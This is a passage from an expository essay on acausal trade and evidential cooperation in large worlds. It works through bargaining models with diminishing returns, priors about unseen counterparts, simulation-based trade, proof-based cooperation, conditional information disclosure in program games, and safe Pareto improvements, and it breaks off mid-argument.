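Preserving the songs has been all or nothing so far. Suppose instead that each civilisation has one unit of resources to divide between its own values and the other type's, and that spending a share *s* on any values produces √*s* for them. A quarter of the unit then produces half as much as the whole. If two types each spend everything on themselves, both would gain if each spent a little on the other's values, because that would produce a lot for those values and take little away from their own.

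How much should each spend on the other? Let each type believe with probability *x* that any other civilisation is of the other type, and let the population be large enough for its own contribution not to matter. If all civilisations spend a share *s* on the other type, each expects to get, per civilisation,

(1 − *x*)√(1 − *s*) + *x*√*s*.

The best share follows in a few steps:

1. A small increase in *s* raises the second part at the rate *x*/(2√*s*) and lowers the first at the rate (1 − *x*)/(2√(1 − *s*)).
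2. At the best share these rates are equal, so √*s*/√(1 − *s*) = *x*/(1 − *x*).
3. Squaring both sides and solving for *s* gives *s* = *x*²/(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²).
4. With this share, each civilisation expects √(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²), compared with 1 − *x* if nobody trades.

When *x* is 1/2, each type spends half its resources on the other and expects 41% more than without trade. When *x* is 1/4, it spends 10% and gains 5%. When *x* is 1/10, it spends 1.2% and gains 0.6%. For small *x*, halving *x* cuts the gain to about a quarter.

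The gain falls twice, because few civilisations would help and those few make the same calculation and so give little. At *x* = 1/10, an ocean-lover thinks that only one civilisation in ten would help it. Each of those thinks ocean-lovers are equally rare, so it gives oceans only 1.2% of its resources, which produces 0.11 for them instead of the 0.71 from an even split. The ocean-lover therefore expects 0.1 × 0.11, or 0.011, from song-lovers. Half of that offsets what its fellow ocean-lovers give to songs, which leaves a gain of 0.0055 on the 0.9 it would have had anyway.

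If every civilisation kept spending half its resources on the other type, both types would be worse off than without trade whenever *x* was below about 0.29.

Treutlein takes the effect and its name, "double decrease", from Stuart Armstrong's 2017 series of LessWrong posts about acausal trade. Each of Armstrong's agents acts only in its own room and is unsure which other rooms are occupied. Treutlein derives the figures above from a bargaining model, but this case doesn't need one, because the types are symmetric and the same share is best for both.

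Divisible favours remove one obstacle. When a favour takes 1 from the giver and brings the recipient 3, trade stops once *x* falls to 1/4. With square-root returns it never stops, because an agent that was spending everything on itself gives up almost nothing with its first small favour. But when trade brings a gain of only 0.6%, it is unlikely to change what anyone does.

### Logarithmic returns

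The size of the second fall depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein also works out the case in which each doubling of the resources spent on some values adds the same amount, so that spending a share *s* of *r* units produces log(*sr*). The best share satisfies *x*/*s* = (1 − *x*)/(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = *x*. The share spent on the other type then falls in proportion to the belief rather than to its square.

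| Belief in the other type (*x*) | Square root: share spent | Square root: gain | Logarithm: share spent | Logarithm: gain, 100 units | Logarithm: gain, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3% | 9% |
| 1/100 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1% | none | 0.7% |

Under logarithmic returns, a civilisation with a billion units that spends a tenth of them on the other type produces 89% of what it could by spending everything. Under square-root returns, the 1.2% it spends produces only 11%. So under logarithmic returns it barely matters that the counterparts cut back, and the gain falls roughly in line with the probability of meeting one. This advantage shrinks when resources are scarce. With 100 units and *x* = 1/100, the best share is a single unit, which produces nothing, so there is no trade.

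Treutlein connects this case to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which the gains from reaching any deal are so large that the parties care much less about how to divide them.

The curves also test a proposal from LessWrong's wiki entry that an agent should do favours for possible partners in proportion to the chance that they exist. Under logarithmic returns, this is the best policy. Under square-root returns, agents who follow it give too much, and at *x* = 1/10 it would leave both types 1.6% worse off than if nobody traded.

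This works only if returns diminish within each region but not across regions. An ocean-lover must care less about each further ocean in its own region, or it has no reason to devote anything to songs. Yet it must care about an ocean in a distant region as much as if its own region had none, because the model adds up what every civilisation contributes. If its interest declined with the total number of oceans in the universe, a large universe would already have enough of them, and one more favour would be worth almost nothing. With no diminishing returns anywhere, the best share to devote to the other type is 0 whenever *x* is below 1/2, unless one side can do favours with unusually few resources, as with the caps. Some human concerns may well have the required form. Someone who wants to relieve suffering might find little left to relieve nearby and still care as much as ever about suffering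 elsewhere. Oesterheld gives a similar example.

### Being rare and being thought rare

A low value of *x* does not always make trade hard for those with unusual values, as an example from Treutlein shows. Three quarters of civilisations are of one type and a quarter are of the other, and all of them agree on these figures whatever their own type. Treutlein assumes square-root returns and divides the gains by a standard bargaining rule. Civilisations of both types then spend about 15% of their resources on the rarer type's values and 85% on the more common type's. The more common type gains about 23%, and the rarer type about 55%.

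Civilisations of the more common type believe that *x* is 1/4. In the table, where both types think they are the majority, that belief brought a gain of only 5%. They do much better here because the rarer type agrees that it is rare, and so is willing to spend most of its resources on the more common type.

Civilisations can disagree about how common each type is even when they all start from the same prior. Suppose that either about 85% of civilisations are ocean-lovers or about 85% are song-lovers, and that the two possibilities are equally likely at the outset. A civilisation that finds itself loving oceans has evidence for the first possibility, and so gives each other civilisation a probability of 3/4 of being an ocean-lover. By the same reasoning, a song-lover gives each other civilisation a probability of 3/4 of being a song-lover. Neither has made a mistake, but they lose most of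 the gains from trade because they disagree. In the extreme case, where all civilisations are certain to be the same type, there is nobody to trade with.

Having more types can make this worse. With square-root returns, a civilisation gains 41% if it assigns probability 1/2 to its own type and 1/2 to one other type. If it divides that second 1/2 equally among ten types, and those types assign probabilities in the same way, the gain falls to about 5%, because each type has to spread its favours over ten sets of values. If every type considered all eleven equally likely, the gain would be about 230%. Variety among counterparts therefore helps only agents who don't think their own type is much more common than each of the others. The calculation assumes that each favour serves only one type, so the gain would fall less if several types valued the same favours.

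### What the model still grants

Treutlein's agents no longer face one identified opponent, but they know how many civilisations there are, which types exist and what each type can do for the others, and they know that everyone else knows it too. The model has a finite number of civilisations and a finite list of types. Treutlein points out that a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite, and that there may be a continuum of value systems. He thinks an infinite universe probably would not change his conclusions, but is less confident about the continuum. He also notes that if there are as many types as civilisations, the expected number of civilisations of any one type stays small however large the universe is, so what each civilisation gives up by cooperating matters again.

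The analysis relies heavily on the common prior. Ocean-lovers and song-lovers may hold different beliefs after learning their own types, but each can work out what the other believes because both started from the same distribution. Suppose instead that ocean-lovers put *x* at 1/2, song-lovers put it at 1/10, and each assumes the other shares its estimate. With square-root returns, ocean-lovers spend half their resources on songs, expecting song-lovers to spend half of theirs on oceans. Song-lovers spend only 1.2% on oceans. By their own estimate of how common song-lovers are, ocean-lovers end up 18% worse off than if they had not traded. Treutlein says that relaxing the common prior could reduce the gains from trade further or break the analysis completely.

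Treutlein's model also fixes in advance which compromise everyone adopts, so it leaves out uncertainty about which one the others will choose. One split stands out when the types are symmetrical, as in the table. But when they differ in numbers, resources or returns, many splits leave both types better off, and the agents have to choose the same one independently.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an equilibrium that doesn't require agents to share beliefs. In this *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of others. A separate concept, the *embedded equilibrium*, takes the true similarities between the agents into account. The ocean-lovers and song-lovers who disagree about *x* fit the subjective definition, since each side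 does what is best given its own beliefs, but the ocean-lovers end up worse off. Agents who saw the results might revise their beliefs, but the ocean-lovers never learn what the song-lovers did.

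## Where beliefs about unseen counterparts could come from

In Treutlein's model, civilisations start with a list of types and a probability for each. In a large population, the ocean-lovers should preserve their songs if they think another civilisation is more than 1/4 likely to be a song-lover, but the model does not include a way for them to estimate that probability. They have never observed another civilisation, so they have to rely on theory, their own case or computation.

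The ocean-lovers need to believe not only that song-lovers exist, but also that song-lovers believe ocean-lovers exist and make their favour depend on what they expect to happen to the songs. With one possible counterpart, responsiveness is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is 0.336, just above the 1/3 that the standard payoffs require.

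### What advanced agents tend to want

According to LessWrong's entry on acausal trade, a superintelligence (an agent far more capable than any human) might conclude that other superintelligences tend to exist because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Survival and resources do too, so an agent might expect distant agents to want all three.

An agent can use this to predict what others are likely to seek once they exist, but not how often they arise. Acausal trade also requires the counterpart to care about something in a place it will never reach, as the song-lovers do, and the usefulness of iron or intelligence gives no reason to expect that. A distant civilisation that needs iron needs it within reach, so the first civilisation doesn't help it by leaving iron in the ground.

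The entry also suggests that it is enough to know that the other agent is a powerful optimiser, has a certain utility function (a numerical measure of what it wants) and can use resources. This relies on the argument from likeness and assumes the utility function is known.

We might learn more about counterparts' values from a theory of how minds evolve. Species whose members cooperate with each other may come to care about strangers, as humans sometimes do. But civilisations may also tend to build AI systems whose goals they fail to control. Most counterparts might then be those systems, and the evolution of their makers would be a poor guide to the systems' goals.

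### One's own case as evidence

LessWrong's entry points out that humans know there are other people with similar goals and minds, even without knowing any particular trading partner. But humans have met many other humans, while each civilisation has observed only itself.

The value of that sample depends on the civilisation's starting belief. Suppose there are two types, and an ocean-lover's starting belief is equivalent to having already seen *a* civilisations of each type. If *a* is large, it starts out confident that the universe is evenly mixed, but if *a* is small, it thinks one type probably makes up nearly the whole universe, without knowing which. After counting itself, the ocean-lover assigns a probability of *x* = *a*/(2*a* + 1) to another civilisation being of the other type.

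| Starting belief (*a*) | Belief in song-lovers (*x*) | Preserve the songs? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | Makes no difference |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | No |

Statisticians have used both *a* = 1 and *a* = 1/2 to represent complete ignorance about a proportion. The ocean-lovers should trade if *a* = 1 and are indifferent if *a* = 1/2, so their decision depends on a value chosen without any observations.

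ECL needs less of this evidence because it restricts trade to agents who reason in much the same way. An ocean-lover that reasons its way to cooperation knows that minds can reason that way, and in a large enough universe it can expect others to do the same. It can also predict them by consulting its own reasoning. Near-copies are therefore the easiest counterparts to form beliefs about, whichever side one takes in the dispute over cooperating with copies.

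Close copies of an agent also have the least to offer it. If the agent loves oceans, a closer copy is more likely to love them too, and then the two have nothing to trade. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) needs counterparts that share the agent's reasoning but not its values, and the agent can't tell from its own case how often agents that reason like it have different values.

Oesterheld uses the example of a box of a million balls to defend relying on faint resemblance. If each ball independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains close to 1,000 blue balls. Likewise, an agent with a small chance of resembling each of many others almost certainly resembles some of them. This argument works only if the chances are independent from one agent to the next. Doubt about whether the universe is large enough to contain other civilisations affects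 all of them at once, so considering more possible counterparts doesn't reduce it.

### Running possible agents

A civilisation with enough computing power might simulate how others develop to see what they come to value. A 2026 forum exchange, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, contains arguments for and against this. The opening post argues that our world is exactly what a trader would simulate, because it shows the period shortly before a civilisation can lock in deals. Even a simulation run for entertainment would reveal who ends up with power and what they value, and traders could buy that information from whoever ran it.

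One participant replies that entertainers might run an event ten times and keep the most entertaining version, which would give the traders a skewed sample. Another raises a more serious problem. There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each can simulate only a sample and decide how to trade from the averages. A civilisation could then free-ride, receiving favours from others that never simulated it while doing none itself, and trade might break down.

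The answer in the thread is that if each civilisation simulates a million others, then on average a million others simulate it. Each civilisation could do favours only for those it sees doing favours. But a simulated civilisation decides whether to do a favour by running simulations of its own, so the regress returns. The simulating program ended the regress by sometimes cooperating without simulating its opponent. The simulations are certain to end only if each program starts at most one new simulation on average, so a program with a million opponents would have to skip all but one in a million of its checks. Checking a single civilisation, picked at random, would avoid this because the simulations would form a single chain.

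Free-riding on the averages may also be less of a threat than it seems. Suppose there are as many song-lovers as ocean-lovers, and each song-lover simulates *m* ocean-lovers and spares its oceans in proportion to the share that preserve their songs. An ocean-lover that lets its songs decay appears in about *m* samples across the universe and lowers the share in each by 1/*m*. The total loss is as much ocean as one song-lover could spare. The ocean-lover cares about oceans everywhere, so defecting loses it 3 and saves it only 1. But free-riding is worthwhile if the song-lovers use a cut-off, such as sparing everything once half the sample has cooperated, because one defector will rarely change whether a sample reaches the cut-off.

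All of this assumes that the simulations resemble civilisations that exist. The thread also suggests inserting one's own universe into the simulations that a simulated civilisation runs, to guarantee trade in both directions. This guarantees only that the simulated civilisation learns about its simulator. The real civilisation, if there is one, runs its own simulations, and these may never include the simulator's universe.

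One participant believes that even causal decision theorists could trade by simulation. A civilisation that cannot tell whether it is the original or a simulation might affect the simulator by what it does. For example, the simulator might spare its oceans only if the simulated civilisation preserves its songs. If sparing the oceans is worth 3 to the civilisation, and it loses 1 by preserving the songs whether or not it is simulated, preserving them is worthwhile when the chance of being the simulation is above 1/3. This gives a causal reasoner a motive to trade, but that chance depends on how many simulators there are and what they want.

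The participants also disagree about how sure anyone can be. The sceptic says that every decision theory has serious flaws, that simulators may not follow one that recommends trade, and that humans may have nothing the simulators want. The other side answers that trade needs only some powerful agents to accept a suitable theory, and that people can be sure murder is wrong without having solved ethics. The sceptic replies that people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas. Confidence in a decision theory would not help either side work out who exists.

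### Weighing every possible program

Instead of sampling, an agent might give every possible counterpart some probability. In a small example from LessWrong's entry, agent T gets most of its value from time and agent S gets most of its value from space, but either may end up in surroundings rich in the wrong resource. The problem is to find the program that would serve T best across all these possibilities. If T's program has plenty of space, it may run S's program, expecting S's program to do the same for T. The example assumes unlimited computing power and takes both agents' values as given.

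Without such a list, the agent needs a rule for weighting the possibilities. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed giving a program of *L* bits a weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight. Physical laws that a short program can describe then get more weight than laws that need a long one, and so do the civilisations that would arise under the simpler laws.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so two languages can give the same program different weights. A translator between them has a fixed length, which limits the difference, but if it takes 100 bits, the weights can still differ by a factor of 10³⁰. Over a long series of observations, the evidence eventually outweighs the initial weights, but the choice of language still matters for a civilisation that has observed no counterparts. Two civilisations that chose different languages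 would also lack the common prior on which Treutlein's analysis relies.

### Too many agents, and rivals among them

There are about 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no civilisation could examine them all. It might not need to, because a random sample can be enough. For example, a random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate the share holding some opinion to within about one percentage point, however large the population. Types of agent too rare to appear in such a sample are also too rare to justify doing them specific favours.

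A civilisation that samples programs by weight draws from agents it considers possible, in proportions it has already assumed, whereas a pollster draws from people who exist. A larger sample therefore gives the civilisation a more precise picture of its own prior but no evidence about which agents exist.

For any supposed counterpart, there may also be a rival who wants the opposite. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same problem, since a different god might punish that belief. Suppose that in a very large population, 30% of civilisations are ocean-lovers, 40% are song-lovers and 30% are song-haters. Each of the other two types spares its oceans only if the ocean-lovers treat the songs as that type wishes. Averaged over every civilisation in the population, the ocean-lovers gain 3 × 0.4 and lose 0.3 by preserving the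 songs, which leaves 0.9. They gain 3 × 0.3 by letting the songs decay, which is also 0.9. In general, if the shares of the three types are *a*, *x* and *y*, the ocean-lovers should preserve the songs only if 3(*x* − *y*) > *a*.

Rivals completely cancel a counterpart's influence only if they are as common as it is. A civilisation that wants dances recorded instead of songs competes for the same archive, but it has no objection to songs. It seems odd for a species to hate songs on planets it will never visit, and a theory of how minds arise might show that such hatred is rare. A prior based on program length gives less reason to expect that, because changing "preserve" to "destroy" barely changes the length of a program.

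### Arguments instead of simulations

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argues against trying to model particular counterparts. He would have each civilisation write out an argument or a formal proof about the other. He rejects the story in which two civilisations reach a bargain by simulating each other's simulations, and so on. An argument can refer to itself and still be finite, as Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma show, so it needs no extra device to stop a regress.

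Critch relies on two of his own results. The first is the theorem that FairBots with a limit on proof length can still cooperate, published in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019). The abstract of the preprint (Critch, 2016) describes this kind of cooperation as "agnostic of the opponent's implementation", but the agent must still have the opponent's code to prove anything about it.

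The second result is the three-agent theorem in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. To use it, an agent has to know that the others run programs of the kind the theorem covers, which requires their code or an equally exact description.

Both results therefore start from information that isolated civilisations lack. A civilisation could add a guess about its counterpart as an axiom, as the earlier one did with G, but the proof would then be only as reliable as the guess. Critch's proposal reduces the computation needed to work out what a belief about a counterpart implies, but it doesn't supply the belief. It can also save less computation than it seems to, because a proof that is only a few lines long may still be hard to find. With 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols to search, and no known shortcut works for every problem.

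In a large group, the theorem's conclusion that everyone cooperates is also too strong. If each member independently cooperates with probability 0.999, the chance that all of them do is 37% for a thousand members and about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand. Payor's lemma works for any statement, so one could replace "everyone cooperates" with "at least nine in ten cooperate". The group would then be trustworthy, in the sense used by *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, if a proof that at least nine in ten cooperate would lead at least that many to do so. But the lemma assumes that verifying this trustworthiness is enough to make that many cooperate. Logic alone can't settle whether this is true of distant civilisations, because it depends on what they are like.

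### Norms that suit many agents

Critch's other main point does not depend on the theorems. He thinks one-to-one deals are an inefficient way to trade, and that a civilisation should do what a very large population would value, so that many counterparts reward it at once. Suppose the counterpart is equally likely to be any of 1,000 types. A favour that only one type wants has a responsiveness of at most 0.001. If 400 types want the same favour and would reciprocate, responsiveness is 0.4, and the favour is worthwhile at the standard payoffs.

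Critch expects the most important agreements to be about norms, and each civilisation to have some influence over which norms the population adopts. His leading candidate is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means not crossing it without the consent of those on the other side. Anyone can notice a boundary and expect others to notice it, whereas nobody could guess a distant civilisation's fashions. Critch thinks human moral philosophy has long attempted something similar by asking what any reflective being should do.

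Such norms have fewer rivals than songs do, because hardly any agent wants others to cross its own boundaries. It is less certain that an agent cares about boundaries in distant regions. Suppose that the first civilisation shares its planet with a weaker species and could take its land. If it would never do so, leaving the land alone is not a concession it can offer in trade. If it is tempted, it gives something up by leaving the land alone, but the trade works only if the second civilisation cares about a species it will never meet. An agent so powerful that it fears nobody also has less reason to support a norm that protects the weak, unless it is unsure how its power compares with that of others.

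Boundaries may also seem fundamental mainly to creatures with skins and property, and some widespread norm may concern a matter that no human has considered. Critch responds to a version of this worry by suggesting that civilisations would prefer norms that newcomers can discover in the time available, and would tolerate some slowness. He concedes that the norms are not so compelling that everyone follows them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. He doesn't estimate how many agents would follow them, and responsiveness depends on that number.

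### What greater intelligence can settle

A far more intelligent civilisation could answer some of these questions. Given a set of physical laws and a young planet, it could in principle calculate how often life appears and what that life comes to want, though the calculation might be very long. It could also discover unnoticed implications of its beliefs, such as that song-lovers are common wherever animals attract mates by singing.

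An agent could not deduce which laws hold elsewhere, how large the universe is, or whether a particular civilisation exists. If it is unsure whether there are song-lovers, it can simulate one universe with them and another without them, but it cannot learn from the simulations which kind of universe it lives in. Deciding in advance to deal only with agents who would accept a certain trade narrows the field to suitable partners, but does not make it more likely that any exist.

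Better reasoning helps a civilisation learn more from what it observes. People could infer little from the dry channels on Mars until they understood how water shapes land. Because the universe is expanding, light still arrives from galaxies that no signal sent today could ever reach, so a civilisation might find signs of others whose future it cannot affect. Those signs would be evidence that the others existed, but they would be old and might reveal little about the others' values.

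More knowledge can also weaken the case for trade. If the second civilisation learned enough to work out for certain whether the songs survived, it would have no evidential reason left to spare the oceans, like the successor who digs up the archive.

### Factions with a common origin

Beliefs about a counterpart would be much better founded if the two parties had once shared a planet. Suppose that several factions cannot agree on how to use the space they can settle, so they divide it to avoid a war. Each sends out probes that carry its values and can build a civilisation on arrival. The expansion of the universe eventually puts some of their regions beyond one another's reach. Probes from a faction that loves oceans then find dry worlds ideal for archives, while probes from a faction that loves songs find worlds covered in water.

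Each probe knows that the other set out and what it valued at launch, and knows that the other has the same knowledge about it. There are only a few factions, so each probe has few possible counterparts to consider. If the factions published the probes' code before launch, a probe could search for a proof that the other would cooperate, as FairBot does. The designers would also have an ordinary causal reason to make their probes cooperate, because the other factions would read the code and design their own probes in response.

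The probes still face the same difficulty as the founders' archive, because a probe may have rewritten its code since launch or failed to settle anywhere. Light from the other region might show how the early settlement went, but not what happened later. The factions also have these advantages only because they were in contact before they separated. A probe needs no theory of which minds the universe tends to produce, because its makers saw the other probe leave. If the factions exchanged code and promises before separating, the arrangement is close to a treaty that nobody can enforce.

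## Unknown payoffs and the choice of a deal

In the program game, both players know that the action labelled "cooperate" helps the other. Isolated civilisations have no such labels for their acts, so the ocean-lovers may be right that song-lovers exist and return favours, and still not know which act would be a favour. Even if they do know, many exchanges could leave both sides better off, and the two sides have to settle on one without talking.

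### What counts as a favour

Suppose the song-lovers are fully responsive, meaning they try to do the ocean-lovers a favour if the ocean-lovers preserve the songs, and do nothing otherwise. They still have to guess what the ocean-lovers would like. They might leave their own oceans untouched when the ocean-lovers care about the animals in the water. If the ocean-lovers think an untouched ocean, where most animals starve young, is worse than an empty one, the favour leaves the ocean-lovers worse off.

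Let *h* be the probability that the return favour is worth −3 to the ocean-lovers instead of +3. Its average value to them is then 3(1 − *h*) − 3*h* = 3(1 − 2*h*). Preserving the songs lowers their payoff by 1, so they gain from the exchange only if 3(1 − 2*h*) > 1, or *h* < 1/3. If *h* is above 1/2, they should refuse the exchange even if preserving the songs doesn't lower their payoff.

A less responsive counterpart leaves less room for error. If responsiveness is *s*, the condition becomes *s*(1 − 2*h*) > 1/3. A counterpart with a responsiveness of 0.6 is worth cooperating with only if *h* is below about 0.22.

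Doubt about the size of the favour matters less, because the model uses only the average payoff. A favour that is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0 is treated the same as one that is certainly worth 3.

The ocean-lovers may also be wrong about the songs. If the song-lovers simply reason the same way, this mistake does not hurt the ocean-lovers, because the song-lovers act on their own guess and never find out what happened to the songs. Each side therefore depends on the other's accuracy, which it cannot causally improve. An evidential reasoner might still study the songs carefully, because doing so is evidence that the song-lovers study the oceans carefully. If careful study would cut the chance of error from 0.3 to 0.1 on both sides, the average value of the return favour would rise from 1.2 to 2.4. Study would then be worth up to 1.2 to the ocean-lovers, provided that the song-lovers were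 certain to match it.

Song-lovers are harder to satisfy if they can predict the fate of the songs and reward only real favours. If the ocean-lovers choose the wrong act with probability *e* and then get nothing in return, cooperation is worthwhile for them only if (1 − *e*)(1 − 2*h*) > 1/3. The left side is 0.48 when both errors have probability 0.2, so cooperation is worthwhile, but it falls to 0.28 when both have probability 0.3, which is too low.

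### Private information in a program game

Rose and Bill could have the same problem if neither knew which cap the other liked. Bill's code might show Rose's program what his program will do without showing what he wants. He could tell her, but information about what someone wants or fears is also useful to an enemy.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, adapt an example about war to show how unknown payoffs can prevent a deal. Country A proposes a division of some territory, and country B either accepts or fights. B knows whether its army is strong or weak, but A does not. Suppose the territory is worth 1, B wins a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong B then expects 0.7 from war, and a weak B expects 0.2.

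If A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, it does best to offer 0.2. A weak B accepts, and A keeps 0.8. A strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.1. A's average is 0.45, while an offer of 0.7, which B would always accept, leaves A with only 0.3. So when B is strong, the countries fight and A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.7, although both would have done better with a division that gave A 0.2 and B 0.8.

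B could let A's inspectors see its army, but they would also learn the location of a weak point. Without an inspection, A does not attack the weak point, because it would have to guess between two possible locations and would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

The revised version of the paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), gives each player a device that reads the other players' devices. It then chooses its owner's action and decides which other players may learn its owner's private information. B's device can refuse to admit the inspectors unless A's device will offer a strong B 0.8 and leave the weak point alone.

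In the proof, devices recognise one another by identity, much as copy-matching programs do. If everyone has submitted the agreed device, the devices share their owners' information and carry out the agreed plan. If one player has submitted a different device, the other devices share information only among themselves and punish that player.

This leads to a folk theorem like the one for known payoffs. A list of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and *interim individually rational*. The second condition means that each player, knowing its own type but only the probabilities of the others' types, must expect at least as much from the agreement as it could get while the others punished it as hard as they could. The punishers do not know the player's type, so the same punishment has to work for every type it might be. The player must also not learn the punishers' types,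 since it might then find a better response to the punishment.

Françoise Forges had proved an earlier theorem for devices that could not disclose anything. Her agreements also had to give no player a reason to pretend to be a different type, and in some games that requirement rules out every efficient outcome (one where no player can do better without another doing worse). Conditional disclosure removes the requirement because the model assumes that disclosure is verifiable, so a player can stay silent but cannot report a false type. The theorem for conditional disclosure also assumes that the players start from a common prior and can all see the same random signal.

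DiGiovanni and Clifton then replace the abstract devices with programs that run one another, like Oesterheld's simulating program. Each program now needs the others' private information before it can play its part, so the chain of simulations is certain to end only when two successive levels both draw a number below ε. The programs share these draws, so they all stop together.

A smaller ε reduces what an opponent can gain by deviating but makes the recursion deeper. The gain is at most the highest payoff in the game multiplied by 1/(1 − ε)² − 1. If the highest payoff is 3 and ε is 0.01, the gain is at most about 0.06, but it takes about 10,000 levels on average to get two low draws in a row. With ε = 0.1, it takes about a hundred levels, and the possible gain rises to 0.7. The number of calls grows exponentially with depth, so the proof that these programs finish is little evidence that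 anyone could run them.

The programs must also be readable without giving away what their owners want to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other's full code inside a sealed box and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects more broadly that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, and that this may be impractical even for agents in contact.

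The ocean-lovers cannot use such a device, because it would have to read the song-lovers' device before deciding whether to disclose, and then send them a message. A civilisation powerful enough to simulate the ocean-lovers might learn what they want, but the ocean-lovers could not make that knowledge conditional on the civilisation's good behaviour.

### Clashing demands

Complete knowledge of each other's wishes does not settle which deal to make. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, which DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote with Nicolas Macé, illustrates this with two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. If the assistants name different slots, no meeting takes place. With Rose and Bill as the two people, the payoffs are:

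| | Bill's program names slot 1 | Bill's program names slot 2 | Bill's program names slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose's program names slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Rose's program names slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Rose's program names slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rose considers submitting a stubborn program that always names slot 1. She thinks Bill may have submitted a flexible program, which names slot 1 against her stubborn program and slot 2 against any other. That would be a sensible choice for him, since it accepts slot 1 when it has to and otherwise gets him his favourite slot.

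Suppose Rose thinks Bill's program is flexible with probability *c* and otherwise always names slot 2. Her stubborn program then gets her 3*c* on average, while a program that always names slot 2 gets her 1 for certain. A flexible program gets her less than 1, because two flexible programs clash. So she should submit the stubborn program if *c* is more than one-third. If Bill reasons the same way about her, both submit stubborn programs and get 0.

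Each program could have read the other, but a stubborn program ignores what it reads. Rose and Bill each did the best they could given their beliefs. The paper calls this a *subjective equilibrium*. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by giving way.

### Renegotiating a clash

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the players' programs behave that never leaves any player worse off than under the original programs, and sometimes leaves a player better off. For example, two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory could hold a lottery instead, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Each side then has the same chance of getting the territory, and both avoid the damage of fighting.

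In the program game, a player can do this by adding a second stage to an existing program, which becomes the default:

```
if the other program also renegotiates:
    work out what the two default programs would do against each other
    if both programs would replace that outcome with the same better one:
        play this program's part in the better one
    otherwise: do what the default would do against the other default
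otherwise: run the default
```

Rose can keep her stubborn program as the default and add an instruction to replace any clash with slot 3. If Bill does the same, they get 1 each instead of 0. If his default accepts her demand, she still gets 3.

Rose might worry that Bill's program will treat her worse because hers is willing to renegotiate. The paper assumes that players are certain this will not happen, and shows that under this assumption a player never expects to lose by adding the second stage. The assumption is plausible if Bill's program responds to how hers behaves. But if the flexible program compares texts exactly, it gives way only to the original stubborn program. It would not give way to hers with the second stage added, and she would lose the 3 she was hoping for.

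The players also have to agree on the replacement. If Rose wants to replace a clash with slot 1 and Bill wants to replace it with slot 2, they face the same bargaining problem again. In the paper's partial solution, each program gives a set of outcomes it would accept, and both play an outcome that appears in both sets. Each set can depend on the other program's set. Rose can then offer slot 3 only if Bill would refuse slot 1, so she doesn't risk ending up with slot 3 when Bill would have accepted slot 1.

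The paper shows that players using such programs can guarantee themselves at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each player gets at least 1. The guarantee also requires Rose to be certain that if she adds outcomes that give Bill no more than this minimum, or no more than he would have got anyway, he will not respond by withdrawing outcomes she prefers.

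Repeated renegotiation does not guarantee much more. If each player expects the other to concede nearly everything in the last round, both will make tiny concessions until then, and they may finish barely above the minimum.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the guarantee doesn't help the players. The outcome where Rose cooperates and Bill defects is efficient, since any change that raised her payoff would lower his. Her lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is therefore −1, which is less than she gets from mutual defection. Two programs could still renegotiate from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but only if both proposed it.

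All of this happens after the programs have read each other and found that their defaults clash. If the ocean-lovers and song-lovers have different exchanges in mind, neither side ever finds out, so they have to choose compatible policies from the start.

### A compromise that nobody negotiates

Treutlein treats ECL as a bargaining problem because its agents have to pick a compromise, although they don't actually bargain. He hopes that if a rule for picking one has good arguments behind it, others looking for a rule would think of it too.

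He first shows that the outcome is efficient only if all the agents maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Suppose that the ocean-lovers give oceans and songs equal weight, while the song-lovers give oceans twice the weight of songs. At the point each has chosen, the ocean-lovers could produce one more unit of ocean by giving up one unit of song, and the song-lovers could produce two more units of song by giving up one unit of ocean. If both did this, the universe would have as much ocean as before and one more unit of song, so the original outcome was not efficient.

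But the waste may be small compared with the effect on who gets what. Take the earlier case in which the two types are equally common and returns grow with the square root of the resources spent. Suppose the ocean-lovers spend half their resources on songs, which is the best share if the song-lovers do the same for oceans.

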